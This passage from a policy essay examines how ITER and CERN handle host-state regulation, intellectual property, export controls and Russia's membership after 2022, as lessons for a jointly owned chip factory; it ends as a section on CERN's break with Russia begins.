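ITER and the regulator have gradually dealt with the objections. Workers repaired the misshapen sectors by adding metal to the edges and machining them back to the right shape. By the end of 2025 they had repaired every affected sector on site.

The safety case was harder. In 2023 ITER acknowledged that it could not yet prove the reactor safe for its whole life, because some of the evidence would come only from running it. It proposed to make the case in stages, with each phase of experiments supplying the data for the next. ASN found this appropriate for an experimental machine but warned that ITER might finish one stage and then be unable to show that the next was safe. That could leave its members with a reactor they were not allowed to run at full power.

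ASN merged with its technical advisory institute in 2025 and became ASNR. French law had classed ITER's vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, although the strongest forces on it come from electromagnetism rather than the pressure of its cooling water. In April 2026, 13 months after ITER applied, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) removed the vessel from that category. In return, ITER must hire an approved outside body to check the vessel's manufacture and installation, and must define which weld flaws are acceptable. The ITER Organization reported in June that its Council expected the decision to save time and money.

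The April decision left the hold point in place, so ITER still needs authorization before it can begin assembling the vessel. The decision required ITER to include the vessel's new safety requirements in its evidence for that hold point, and gave it up to 12 months to submit them. ASNR expected ITER's application for authorization in 2026. The timing is now tight because the last two modules are due in the pit by mid-2027. If ITER applied at the end of 2026 and the regulator again had a year to decide, all nine modules could wait for months before welding was allowed.

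Although ITER has immunity from French courts, it can choose to use them to contest a French regulator's decisions. According to the April decision, ITER has two months to challenge it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

The seven members had no vote on any of this. That is reassuring if the regulator is competent and neutral, as ASN seems to have been in 2022. Rival owners of a chip factory would have to judge whether their host's regulators would be too, particularly if the host was an ally of one owner.

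### CERN's two hosts

CERN began on Swiss land at Meyrin, outside Geneva, under an agreement with the Swiss government signed in 1955. Ten years later it expanded across the border into France under two more agreements, one between France and Switzerland on extending the site and one between France and CERN on CERN's legal status in France. France and CERN revised their agreement in 1972. Most of the Large Hadron Collider's tunnel now lies under France.

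France and Switzerland both treat CERN's premises as inviolable and give CERN immunity from their courts, much as France does for ITER. Within the CERN site, each country's law applies on its own side of the border unless an agreement provides otherwise. This is awkward for a cleaning firm whose employees work in both countries on the same day. In 2010 the two countries signed a protocol that lets one country's law govern a service contract that covers work on both sides.

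France and Switzerland made an agreement with CERN on radiation safety in the same year, and French and Swiss authorities now oversee it jointly. Unlike ITER, CERN is not a licensed nuclear installation under French law, so its relationship with the regulators depends more on cooperation among the three parties.

Having two hosts gives CERN some protection. Visitors and goods can arrive through either country, and the laboratory can draw electricity from both, though most of it comes from France. But the collider crosses the border, so either host could stop it alone. Rivals who wanted two hosts so that neither could shut down their chip factory would need a production line that could run on either side of the border without the other.

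### What a host could still do to a member

A host state could obstruct one member's staff through its control of entry and residence papers. ITER staff need no residence permit once they have a special card, but French officials issue the card, and the headquarters agreement sets no deadline for doing so. France promises only to do its best to ease entry and exit for visiting researchers and outside experts. At CERN, people who stay for long periods generally need papers from both host states.

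A host can also block some goods. ITER's exemption from import bans does not cover bans based on safety, security or non-proliferation law, and a host has some room to decide what those laws cover. European sanctions complicated deliveries of Russian components after 2022, although they were not meant to harm ITER.

The regulator's refusal in 2022 affected one member's goods, because both misshapen sectors came from South Korea. But ASN objected to the sectors' dimensions and addressed its demands to the ITER Organization. Nothing in its letter suggests that it would have treated European sectors differently.

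Electricity is a less selective means of pressure, since cutting it would hurt every member at once. CERN's experience in 2022 shows how much a laboratory depends on its hosts' grid. Europe was short of energy that autumn, and CERN voluntarily shut down its accelerators two weeks early to help. The shutdown applied to all its users.

The host state's police have full powers outside the site. In 2009 French officers arrested a French-Algerian physicist at a home in the town of Vienne. He worked on one of CERN's experiments for a Swiss university, and a French court later convicted him on a terrorism charge. The inviolability of CERN's premises did not protect him at the home. He was a French citizen, so the case did not put a host in conflict with another member. Arresting a Chinese or American engineer on the way home from a joint chip factory would be much more serious, and ITER's rules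 give ordinary staff no immunity from arrest.

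## How know-how is shared, kept secret or withheld

ITER's members must share what they invent while building the reactor. They can keep their older trade secrets, and no member has to hand over anything its export control laws forbid. CERN must publish its results and stay out of military work. ITER helped China and Russia build industries, and the United States now sees China as its main competitor in fusion.

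### A pump with three kinds of knowledge in it

Suppose an American company makes a vacuum pump for ITER. The pump contains a seal that the company patented in 2015 for another customer, and a coating whose recipe it has always kept secret. While working on the ITER contract, the company's engineers invent a sensor that detects worn bearings.

An annex to the ITER Agreement, in the text that the European Commission published, sets different rules for "generated" and background intellectual property. The sensor is generated, because it came out of work for ITER. The seal and the recipe are background, which a contributor owned before the project or developed outside it.

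American law determines whether the company or the US government owns the sensor. Either way, the United States must give the ITER Organization and the other six members a free, irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. Chinese scientists could therefore install the sensor in a state-funded tokamak without paying. For commercial fusion plants, the United States must offer the other members a licence that they can pass on to their own companies. It can charge for this licence, but must offer terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. If nobody else had a licence, there would be no price for comparison, and any argument over a fair price would go through the treaty's weak dispute procedure.

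The company keeps its patent on the seal. The other members get a free licence for public research only if ITER needs the seal, for example to run or repair the reactor. They can pass that licence on only to research institutes and universities. For commercial fusion, the American side must use its "best efforts" to sell the seal on reasonable terms or to license the patent.

The company also keeps the coating recipe. If the ITER Organization needs the recipe to build, run or repair the reactor, it gets a free licence for those purposes but must keep the recipe confidential. The other members get no free licence. If China wanted the coating for its own public research, the American side would have to try either to license the recipe for a fee or to sell China finished pumps, which would keep the recipe secret.

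| Part of the pump | Owner | Free licence | Commercial fusion use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor | The company or the US government | ITER Organization and all members, for public fusion research | The US must offer a licence, and can charge for it |
| Patented seal | The company | ITER Organization and all members, for public fusion research, if ITER needs the seal | Best efforts to sell the part or license the patent |
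| Secret coating | The company | ITER Organization only, to build, run and repair the reactor | Best efforts to sell the part or license the recipe |

The annex encourages, but does not require, licensing for uses outside fusion. Chip factories also use vacuum pumps, but the company would not have to license the sensor to a firm that makes pumps for them.

If the ITER Organization misused the recipe, it would owe damages. But the members fund the organization, so the United States would pay part of the damages itself, and no payment could make the recipe secret again.

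A company that supplies an ITER Domestic Agency must declare its background knowledge before it wins the contract, according to *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013). It can change the declaration later only with a justification that the ITER Organization accepts. A company that forgot to list a secret coating, for example, could not simply mark its reports as confidential afterwards. The ITER Organization uses its *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024) to ask bidders which outsiders already know each secret and whether those outsiders signed confidentiality agreements. Under Fusion for Energy's contract terms (2022), if a European supplier sells a patent that ITER depends on, the buyer takes on the supplier's obligations.

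*The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database that records these declarations, new inventions and licences. Members can use it to see what they could ask to license. Specialists from the Domestic Agencies have met every year since 2009 to review the database and discuss other issues.

The ITER Organization owns whatever its staff invent, including staff on loan from a member, and must license it free to all seven members for fusion research. Members that want to license new inventions to companies from non-member countries must follow rules that the Council sets unanimously. Russia can therefore veto the terms on which a British company could get a licence.

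Licences and the obligations behind them remain in force after a member leaves. If the United States left ITER, China would keep its free licence to the sensor. The United States would presumably have no claim to anything the others invented after it left.

### National export law comes first

Article 20 of the ITER Agreement limits members to peaceful uses of the material, equipment and technology they get from the project. They may not pass any of it to outsiders for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. These limits do not apply to anything a member develops independently. The article provides for consultation and a common policy but not for inspections, so the members mostly have to trust one another.

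Under paragraph 5 of the article, no member has to transfer anything "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations", even if the treaty would otherwise require it. This exception also applies to the intellectual property annex, which is part of the treaty. If the United States put the sensor on its export control list and refused to send the drawings to China, China would still have a licence to use the sensor but would have to work out how to make one.

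The United States could also withhold the pump itself. Paragraph 5 also covers laws passed after 2006, so a member could pass a new one and rely on it. In principle, one government's export law could stop a machine that six other members had helped to pay for. It is unclear whether that government would have to make up for the missing part in cash. Still, the negotiators probably had little choice, because the United States and others were unlikely to sign a treaty that overrode their export controls.

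Export law can also restrict what engineers tell one another, since American rules may treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) warned American suppliers that some of the partners' representatives had ties to institutions "of concern", which meant extra licensing requirements. Published designs were not controlled, but refinements that amounted to production know-how might be. The American national laboratories obtained export licences covering the ITER Organization, its partners and their representatives so that they would not have to ask permission each time.

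American officials could be quick when they wanted to cooperate. The United States is contributing a system to ITER that recovers unburned deuterium and tritium from the reactor's exhaust. Tritium is also used in nuclear weapons, so the system might have been difficult to clear for export. On 17 October 2007, a week before the ITER treaty took effect, Oak Ridge's managing contractor asked the US Department of Commerce how it classified the system. Two days later the department put both the equipment and the technology in EAR99, a catch-all category for goods that usually need no export licence. Exporting either for use in weapons would still require a licence.

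ITER also set up a working group of about twenty people from the members' governments, Domestic Agencies and export control authorities. A US Department of Energy official chaired it in its early years. The group had no power to interfere with any member's licensing decisions. The ITER Organization's *Anything to declare?* reports that Akko Maas, an ITER official, compared the reactor's parts with the members' control lists so that customs would not stop any parts on their way to France. Maas (2013) reported in *Export Control* that by late 2013 ITER had issued 20 end-user certificates, which identify an item's user to the exporting government.

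There seems to be no public case of a member using paragraph 5 to withhold, delay or redesign an ITER component. That is encouraging, but a part waiting for an export licence would be hard to distinguish from ITER's many other late parts. The nearest examples come from the sanctions on Russia. The European Union has exempted ITER's work from them, but director-general Pietro Barabaschi still acknowledged administrative and shipping difficulties in 2024, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

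ITER's good record may not carry over to chips. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in order to slow its progress. If a joint factory's treaty contained paragraph 5, the United States could withhold the factory's most important machines without breaching the treaty, but Congress might refuse to approve a treaty that left the paragraph out.

### CERN's duty to publish

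Under its Convention, CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available in some other way. ITER must also publish its scientific results, but it can wait a "reasonable period" while inventors apply for patents.

The rule in CERN's treaty limits the work that CERN does and leaves readers free to use the results as they like. In 1993, CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain, so armies could use it as freely as anyone else. ITER's treaty restricts what members do with the technology, but it doesn't bind a country outside the treaty that reads a published ITER paper.

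CERN can be open because knowing the mass of a particle gives no country much of an advantage over another. Its duty to publish covers the results of its own work, so companies that supply its magnets can still keep their manufacturing methods secret. A verification chip would probably need both openness and secrecy. Its design could be as open as CERN's results, as Petrie and colleagues propose, but chipmakers would want their processes protected at least as well as ITER protects the coating recipe.

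### The industries that ITER helped to build

ITER's clearest effect on industry was in superconducting wire. Two of its magnet systems needed more than 600 tonnes of niobium-tin strand, but world production had never exceeded 15 tonnes a year. Production had to rise about tenfold, and nine suppliers in six countries took part, according to the ITER Organization's *How niobium-tin came out of the niche*.

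China's supplier, Western Superconducting Technologies (2015), says it was founded on 28 February 2003, the month China joined the ITER negotiations, and describes ITER as its main aim. In the ITER Organization's *Conductors on the Silk Road*, the head of ITER's magnet division recalled visiting in 2003 and seeing only "green fields". The company later reached full industrial production of two kinds of superconducting strand. China made about 65 percent of the conductor for the large ring-shaped magnets around the vessel, and it finished its strand for ITER in 2017 after a ten-year campaign.

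China already had the underlying science before ITER, since the company dates the country's first niobium-titanium wire to 1967. ITER provided a customer large enough to justify a factory, and its strict quality checks probably taught the company a good deal about consistent production.

The company listed in Shanghai in 2019. The Shanghai Stock Exchange describes it as China's only commercial producer of superconducting wire and a major producer of titanium for aircraft. The titanium business may not use anything learned through ITER, but other members could hardly tell whether engineers who learned to process metal for a reactor were using the same skills on military aircraft. This makes Article 20's promise of peaceful use difficult to check.

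Russia seems to have gained a similar industry, though the evidence is thinner. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) cited unnamed reports that ITER's greatest benefit for Russia was a domestic superconducting materials industry. Russian state media have an interest in presenting the project as worthwhile, but the claim is plausible because Russia was one of the six members that made cable for the toroidal field coils. Rosatom's *ITER and Beyond* adds that Russia's next large tokamak, planned for 2030, will use technologies Russia developed for ITER.

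The United States wanted the same kind of benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) describes a 2005 law requiring that American firms make at least a proportionate share of ITER's high-technology components and that the United States have full access to the reactor's data. *ITER Value* (2025), from US ITER, the office that manages the American contribution, lists know-how, intellectual property and national supply chains among the gains, with suppliers in 46 states. US ITER is bound to be positive about its own project, but American companies have certainly learned to make large fusion components.

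### How much of China's rise comes from ITER

China has advanced in much more than wire. In an interview in Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, recalled that China started with "extremely small" laboratories and little know-how, and said it is now among the world leaders in fusion. Richard Pitts, a physicist at ITER, said that China had learned a great deal from the project and was applying it to its own machines, according to Deccan Herald's *Clean, limitless energy exists*. The interview may favour China, because Xinhua is a state news agency and Bécoulet has worked with Chinese colleagues since 1991 and won a Chinese state prize, but Pitts's similar view makes it more credible.

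China also received help with its tokamaks outside the ITER treaty. It worked closely with France on its most modern one. Scott Hsu, a former fusion coordinator at the US Department of Energy, said in The Wire China's *China and the U.S. Take Split Approach to Fusion* that EAST, another Chinese tokamak, is largely based on an American design that nobody had built. He added that American collaboration had provided many of the analysis tools for designing BEST, China's new tokamak, and that Americans had sat on BEST's board.

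Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), a Washington research group, estimates that China has also put at least $6.5 billion into fusion infrastructure since 2023. Some knowledge spreads without cooperation. A year after the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems published papers on its powerful new magnets, a Shanghai start-up published a paper on a very similar magnet.

ITER's contribution is fairly clear in superconducting wire but much harder to measure in fusion as a whole. It probably sped up China's rise, but China had the money and the other partners to advance without ITER.

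### A reason to stay, or a transfer to regret

These gains can help hold a joint project together. A government that is building up an industry through ITER has a reason to keep paying and to put up with rivals on the Council. The other members benefit too. A Chinese-led consortium is assembling the reactor, and Bécoulet said it was doing better than expected on time and cost. ITER has also agreed to help start up BEST, which is technically close to a small ITER, so that ITER's staff can test their procedures before their own machine is ready, according to Xinhua's Korean-language report on the interview (2026). In September 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement at an event hosted by a Chinese state fusion company, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026).

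Know-how gives a member a reason to stay only while that member has more to learn. China, for example, would keep its wire factory and its licences if it left ITER. The members' main reasons to stay now are the coming experiments and whatever they can still learn from assembling the machine.

Many Americans think the same exchange is a mistake, or at least that it should stop. A commission convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project, with two US senators among its chairs, wants Washington to declare fusion a national security priority and warns that China could dominate the industry. The Department of Energy discouraged American scientists from attending a fusion conference in Chengdu in October 2025, and researchers heard that going could endanger their funding, according to The Wire China. The House Select Committee on China has accused the department of failing for decades to protect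 its research from Chinese exploitation, though its complaint was about research ties with China in general, not ITER.

The United States can do little about the know-how it has already shared through ITER, because the research licences are irrevocable. It can use paragraph 5 to withhold further know-how, but that would risk delaying a reactor it has helped to pay for, and other members could withhold theirs from American firms.

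Attitudes to sharing fusion know-how have changed partly because fusion seems closer. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that commercial fusion power could be as little as eight years away. ITER's members had decades to share knowledge before it seemed valuable enough to compete over. Chipmaking know-how is already valuable, so the owners of a chip factory would have to agree on what to share before they were used to working together.

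## How ITER kept Russia as a member after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, four of ITER's other six members imposed sanctions on it: the European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea. The other two, China and India, did not condemn the invasion. Under the voting weights in the 2006 draft rules, the four sanctioning members had six of the nine votes on the ITER Council, enough to pass any ordinary decision that Russia opposed. But they could not vote Russia out, because the treaty has no expulsion clause. Nearly five years after the invasion, Russia is still a full member, and one of its leading science officials says the country will soon take up posts in ITER's management.

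### The first weeks

Many European research bodies quickly broke with Russia. By mid-March 2022, CERN had suspended Russia's observer status, and the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany, was suspending its agreements with Russian institutions. According to Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project ‘not an easy subject’* (2022), Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists also wanted Russia out of ITER, but ITER stayed silent.

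On 15 March Jan Panek, a senior European Commission official responsible for ITER, told a committee of the European Parliament that the treaty did not allow the exclusion of a signatory. Panek thought a lesser sanction was technically possible but expected the seven members to find it hard to agree on one. It is unclear what sanction Panek had in mind, since the treaty has no procedure for suspending a member's vote either. Panek also pointed out that Europe could act alone by ending its work with Russian companies on the parts Europe had to supply.

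The other members also needed Russian hardware. Russia was responsible for 25 of the machine's systems, including eight gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. Those eight were a third of the planned total. Russia was also making the dome at the bottom of the vessel, which helps remove heat and waste gas, and had delivered a full-scale prototype two months before the invasion.

### What the European exemption covers

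In April 2022 the EU banned public support for Russian state bodies but made an exception for ITER. Article 5l of its main sanctions regulation (European Union, 2023, consolidated text) bars EU, Euratom and national programmes from giving money or any other benefit to a Russian organization that is more than half state-owned or under state control. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that runs Russia's Domestic Agency for ITER, fits that description. The article exempts cooperation between governments under the ITER Agreement or on space programmes.

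The exemption lifts only that ban. Article 5k separately stops public bodies in the EU from giving contracts to Russian firms, or to firms that rely on a Russian subcontractor for more than a tenth of the contract's value. National authorities can choose to allow exceptions for civil nuclear research. This is close to the step Panek had suggested Europe could take alone. Other articles cut listed Russian banks off from the messaging systems banks use to move money, and limit the engineering and testing services European companies can sell in Russia.

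A European official could work lawfully with Rosatom on a magnet and still have trouble finding a bank to process the payment or a ship to carry it. To survive a similar crisis, a jointly owned chip factory would need sanctions exemptions that also covered its carriers, banks and insurers, preferably written into the owners' laws beforehand.

Even so, ITER was in a better position than private companies. Sanctions disrupted shipments from a Moscow supplier to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which had no treaty to rely on.

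### Why the American decision did not reach ITER

The United States imposed economic sanctions and export controls soon after the invasion but did not announce a policy on scientific ties until 11 June 2022. The White House's *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022) committed the government to winding down research relationships with institutions affiliated with the Russian state and with the people who worked for them. Agencies could finish projects begun before the invasion but could not start new ones in the affected fields. Universities and other non-government bodies could decide for themselves.

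Read literally, the guidance would have covered Rosatom and almost everyone who works on ITER in Russia, but it applied only as far as American and international law allowed. Ambrose, who covers science policy at the American Institute of Physics, explained that partnerships required by binding international agreements would continue, and gave ITER as an example. A White House spokesperson told Ambrose that there was "no provision for expulsion of a member state".

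The United States could also have left ITER itself, but it would still have owed its components, and Russia would have kept its vote.

Leaving would have cost Russia much the same. In December 2022 Anatoly Krasilnikov, the head of Russia's ITER agency, said that a departing member would still have to supply all its hardware and help pay to restore the site, so it would be "silly" to go. The Russian state news agency TASS reported his remarks in *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies*. Krasilnikov was right about the hardware, but a member that leaves during construction owes nothing for decommissioning.

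### The Council keeps meeting

The Council had chosen a European chair and a Russian vice-chair a few months before the war, according to Hoist Magazine's *ITER evaluates progress of construction, manufacturing & assembly*. The vice-chair, Viktor Ilgisonis, is director for research and development at Rosatom, a Russian state corporation.

The ITER Council's first regular meeting after the invasion took place on 15 and 16 June 2022, four days after the White House announcement. About 60 people attended on site and others joined by video (ITER Organization, 2022). Director-general Bernard Bigot had died in May, so the members urgently needed to appoint a successor, and any one of them could have blocked the choice. On 15 September they met in Paris, interviewed the finalists and unanimously appointed Pietro Barabaschi. Four of the seven members had sanctions on Russia at the time, so the vote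 is good evidence that both sides wanted the project to continue.

Russia's consent has also mattered to countries outside ITER. When Britain decided in 2023 not to rejoin ITER through Euratom, it considered a looser association instead. Every member, including Russia, would have had to approve this, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023). Asking Russia would have been awkward because Britain was arming Ukraine.

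### A magnet from Saint Petersburg

The most visible test of the arrangement was poloidal field coil 1 (PF1), a superconducting ring magnet nine metres across that weighs about 160 tonnes. PF1 is the smallest and highest of six magnets that lie horizontally around the outside of the reactor at different heights. Together they shape the plasma and keep it away from the walls. The other five could not simply replace PF1, because each pushes on the plasma from a different position.

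Europe could perhaps have made a replacement for PF1, since it was responsible for the other five rings and had a workshop on the ITER site for winding the larger ones, but that would have taken years. According to the ITER Organization's *The top ring is on its way* (2022), a Rosatom institute developed the main technologies and a Saint Petersburg shipyard made the coil. Workers spent from 2016 to 2019 on its eight double layers of superconductor alone.

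| Date | What happened to PF1 |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Passed its factory tests, within weeks of the invasion |
| May 2022 | Planned departure, missed for lack of a ship |
| 1 November 2022 | Left the shipyard on the Neva, then moved to a seagoing vessel at the port of Bronka |
| 9 January 2023 | Reached Marseille's industrial harbour |
| 10 February 2023 | Reached the ITER site at about 4:15 in the morning |

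The magnet left nearly six months late. Sanctions kept Russian-registered ships out of European ports, so the magnet needed a foreign ship whose owner was willing to load in Russia. In July Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Fusion for Energy, said some Russian shipments had stopped because "we are not finding a way to move items". Biagioni expected this to delay the whole project. An ITER spokesman disagreed and said the war had had "remarkably little effect", according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022).

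The spokesman was closer to the truth, because in late 2022 ITER was still a few years away from installing the PF1 ring. The ring sits above the nine modules of the reactor's core, and crews had installed only seven of those by November 2026. If the sanctions had held up a part that crews were waiting for, a six-month delay could have stopped the assembly.

On the last part of PF1's journey, 70 gendarmes protected the convoy as it covered 105 kilometres of French road over four nights, according to the ITER Organization (2023). France provided this protection while helping to enforce European sanctions against Russia, which shows how far the exception for ITER went. With PF1's arrival, every member had delivered at least one of its major components.

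### Smaller loads, payments and travel

Russia sent electrical equipment overland throughout 2022, and it arrived only weeks late. Less is known about Russia's cash contribution. The banking restrictions must have made it harder to pay, but Russia evidently managed, because in June 2023 the Council noted with appreciation that all members were still meeting their commitments in cash and in kind.

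There seems to be no public account of whether Russia insured the magnet. If it bore the risk of loss until delivery, as the United States does under its 2012 arrangement, shipping the magnet uninsured would have meant risking six years' work at sea. In October 2024 Barabaschi mentioned administrative difficulties, which could have involved payments, insurance or visas, but he gave no details. He said the tensions had not affected how ITER carried out the project, according to AFP.

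Sanctions had already interfered with travel in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The Council was due to meet in Saint Petersburg that June, but American delegates had difficulty travelling to Russia, so all seven members agreed to meet in France instead. Physics World's *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council* reports that the Russian hosts were disappointed but accepted that they could not hold the meeting without the United States. The director-general at the time, Osamu Motojima, wanted ITER to stay neutral and "outside of the world political loops".

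In February 2023 Krasilnikov joined by video from Russia to celebrate PF1's arrival. Travel seems to have become easier since then. Barabaschi has visited Russia several times, and in June 2026 senior representatives of all seven members gathered at the site for the Council's 38th meeting.

### The auditors' warning

In November 2022, soon after PF1 left Saint Petersburg, the European Court of Auditors warned that Russia's involvement in ITER "presents a risk of further delays and increased costs". The court, which checks how the EU spends its money, noted that Russia still had to deliver several components and pay annual contributions. The warning appeared in an audit of the EU's joint undertakings, public bodies that include Fusion for Energy.

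Fusion for Energy replied that it could not yet quantify the possible effect, according to Science|Business. The ITER Organization's spokesman objected more firmly, saying that he saw no reason to expect Russian delays and that contacts in the Russian government had promised full support, a promise quoted in the headline of Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. The promise was weak evidence, because the same government had denied that it was about to invade Ukraine, but Russia has broadly kept it.

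The auditors had identified a real risk, but it has not caused much visible damage so far. The ITER Organization does not list Russian deliveries among the main causes of its nine-year delay. The war made energy and materials more expensive, and Biagioni called the resulting increase in Europe's costs noticeable but not major. Europe would have had to pay that increase even if Russia had left ITER on the first day of the war.

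The risk will last as long as Russia has parts to deliver. Its share includes panels for the vessel's inner wall, which will probably take years to finish, since Europe began full production of its own panels only in 2025.

### The argument over Russia's seat

The dispute in Brussels became more public in May 2025, when Alice Teodorescu Måwe, a member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party, submitted a written question to the European Commission. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), she called Russia's full membership "deeply problematic" but accepted that excluding a member would endanger the project. According to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, the KSE Institute's entry in a Ukrainian database of organizations with ties to Russia, three members of the party asked how the Commission would end Russia's participation and complained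 that the EU's plan to stop depending on Russian energy did not cover fusion.

Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, replied in July that only Russia could decide to leave and that its influence was "minimised", according to a Euractiv summary in Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project* (2025). The first claim is correct, but the second is hard to reconcile with the rules, which give Russia the same vetoes as before the war. Russians also made up 8.5 percent of ITER's staff in 2024, according to the ITER Organization, almost as high as Russia's share of construction costs.

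Ukrainian critics think the legal argument is partly an excuse. Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, accepts that CERN and ITER have different legal structures but argues that CERN's break with Russia shows what political will can do. Lapenko works for DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, and has three main complaints about ITER:

- Russian institutes gain knowledge of superconductors, magnets and extreme cold that could have military uses.
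- Some of those institutes also work for Russia's defence sector.
- ITER's legal immunities make it harder to check whether anyone is using the project to get around sanctions.

Lapenko's comparison with CERN holds only in part, because ITER's members have no legal way to remove Russia, even if they wanted to. But the governments can choose how closely they work with it. DiXi Group recommends talks between governments on limiting Russia's role, and audits of deliveries that involve sanctioned organizations. The audits look more practical, since they would not require Russia to give up anything it has under the treaty.

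There is strong evidence that Rosatom does military work. It develops and makes Russia's nuclear warheads, and it runs the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces seized from Ukraine. *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that Rosatom now makes conventional weapons on a large scale. The head of one Rosatom institute said on state television in 2026 that it produces more than 100,000 drone warheads a year.

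Part of that military work may share a site with work for ITER. Rosatom built a plant in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year for the reactor's components, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, a Turkish outlet's summary of a Euronews report. Rosatom's main factory in Glazov is the Chepetsk Mechanical Plant, and RUSI cites Ukrainian intelligence that the company also makes armour-piercing tank rounds. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and even if it is right, nothing suggests that the ammunition uses anything Rosatom learned through ITER. But an outsider would struggle to prove that the two kinds of work were separate.

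RUSI wants the EU to sanction all of Rosatom, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The proposal mainly targets reactor fuel and power stations, but it would also cover Russia's ITER agency, which belongs to Rosatom, unless the EU kept its exemption.

ITER probably does little to finance Rosatom. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, told the state broadcaster's news site that investment by Russian companies and research teams provides 90 percent of the country's contribution (Mulko, 2026, *Falkov notes the unifying role of the ITER project*). That fits ITER's system of payment in components, under which Russia's money goes mostly to Russian firms. Rosatom earns much more from European imports of Russian nuclear fuel. RUSI puts imports of fuel assemblies and related parts alone at €465 million in 2025. The critics' worries about know-how and about the respectability that ITER gives Rosatom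 are better founded.

ITER's leaders mainly answer that cooperation is worth preserving and that the machine needs Russia. In 2024 Barabaschi called it "a source of pride" that engineers and scientists could still work together. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, was asked in Saint Petersburg in December 2026 whether the project could go ahead without Russia. He said no, according to the Russian online newspaper Vek's *Russia provides more than 9% of the cost of the ITER reactor* (2026), which cited TASS.

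Bécoulet's answer would have been easier to defend in 2022, when PF1 was still in Saint Petersburg. Vek adds that some of Russia's components have no equivalent in the world. That may be true of particular designs, but other members make two-thirds of the gyrotrons, and several share the work on the inner wall. If Russia stopped delivering now, the others could probably replace most of what was missing, but it would take several more years and a great deal of money.

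### New agreements and promised posts

ITER's recent cooperation with Russia goes beyond component deliveries. In June 2026 Barabaschi spoke at the Saint Petersburg International Economic Forum and signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow laboratory where Soviet scientists assembled the first tokamak in 1954. The two sides will exchange information, run joint research programmes, train young engineers and supervise doctoral students together. The institute also gave Barabaschi an honorary doctorate, according to the ITER Organization (2026).

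The Kurchatov agreement weakens the argument that ITER has no choice. The treaty binds members to accept Russia's vote, staff and components, but it does not seem to have required a new research partnership with one of the institutes that Lapenko links to defence work. The partnership may have good scientific reasons. When a Kurchatov delegation came to France in July, the two sides discussed joint work on disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the plasma that can damage a tokamak. The next day Falkov arrived with a delegation of 20 and called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to the ITER Organization.

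Jørgensen visited the site on 7 September and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). Two days later Euronews reported that Brussels faces a dilemma because it is preparing a strategy to lead the world in fusion while its main fusion project still relies on Russian expertise.

In December Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, said there was an agreement that Russia would take "a number of places" in ITER's management. The Russian state media outlet Prime reported his claim in *Russia will take a number of places in ITER's management structure* (2026). Kovalchuk did not name the posts or say who had agreed.

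If Kovalchuk meant the most senior posts, the Council would have to approve each appointment, and Euratom and any one other member could together block it under the 2006 voting weights. The director-general can fill lower posts alone. Barabaschi will need every member's consent to stay on after late 2027, so he has a reason to keep on good terms with all of them, including Russia.

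## Why CERN ended cooperation with Russia, and what explains the difference

On 16 June 2022 the ITER Council, which had a Russian vice-chair, finished a two-day meeting. On the same day the CERN Council declared that it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia. Many of the same European governments were represented on both councils. Russia was a member of ITER but had only a contract with CERN, and this legal difference is the usual explanation for the different outcomes. It explains why Russia kept its seat at ITER, but not why the other members went on working with it. Russia also co-owned two research machines in Germany, and although it kept its shares in both, its partners stopped working with it within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

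### Partners through the Cold War

CERN's oldest partner in the Soviet Union was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which the Soviet Union and its allies founded in 1956 as their counterpart to CERN. The two laboratories exchanged staff and equipment throughout the Cold War, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015). In 1967 CERN signed its first formal agreement with the Soviet Union, which gave its physicists access to a new accelerator near Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world. The cooperation continued after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia the following year.

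Before 2022 CERN had excluded a country's scientists only once, according to Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. In 1993 it shut out Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a binding UN Security Council decision. Altmann and colleagues oppose the break with Russia, partly because the Security Council had not mandated it. But Russia, the United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions, so a laboratory that waited for a mandate could never act against any of them.

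CERN had changed since 1968, when none of its member states belonged to the Soviet bloc. By 2022 six former members of the bloc had joined, including Poland and the Czech Republic. Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016, and its scientists worked on many of the experiments. Russia had therefore invaded a country that took part in CERN, which the Soviet Union had not done in 1968.

### How the Council ended the agreements

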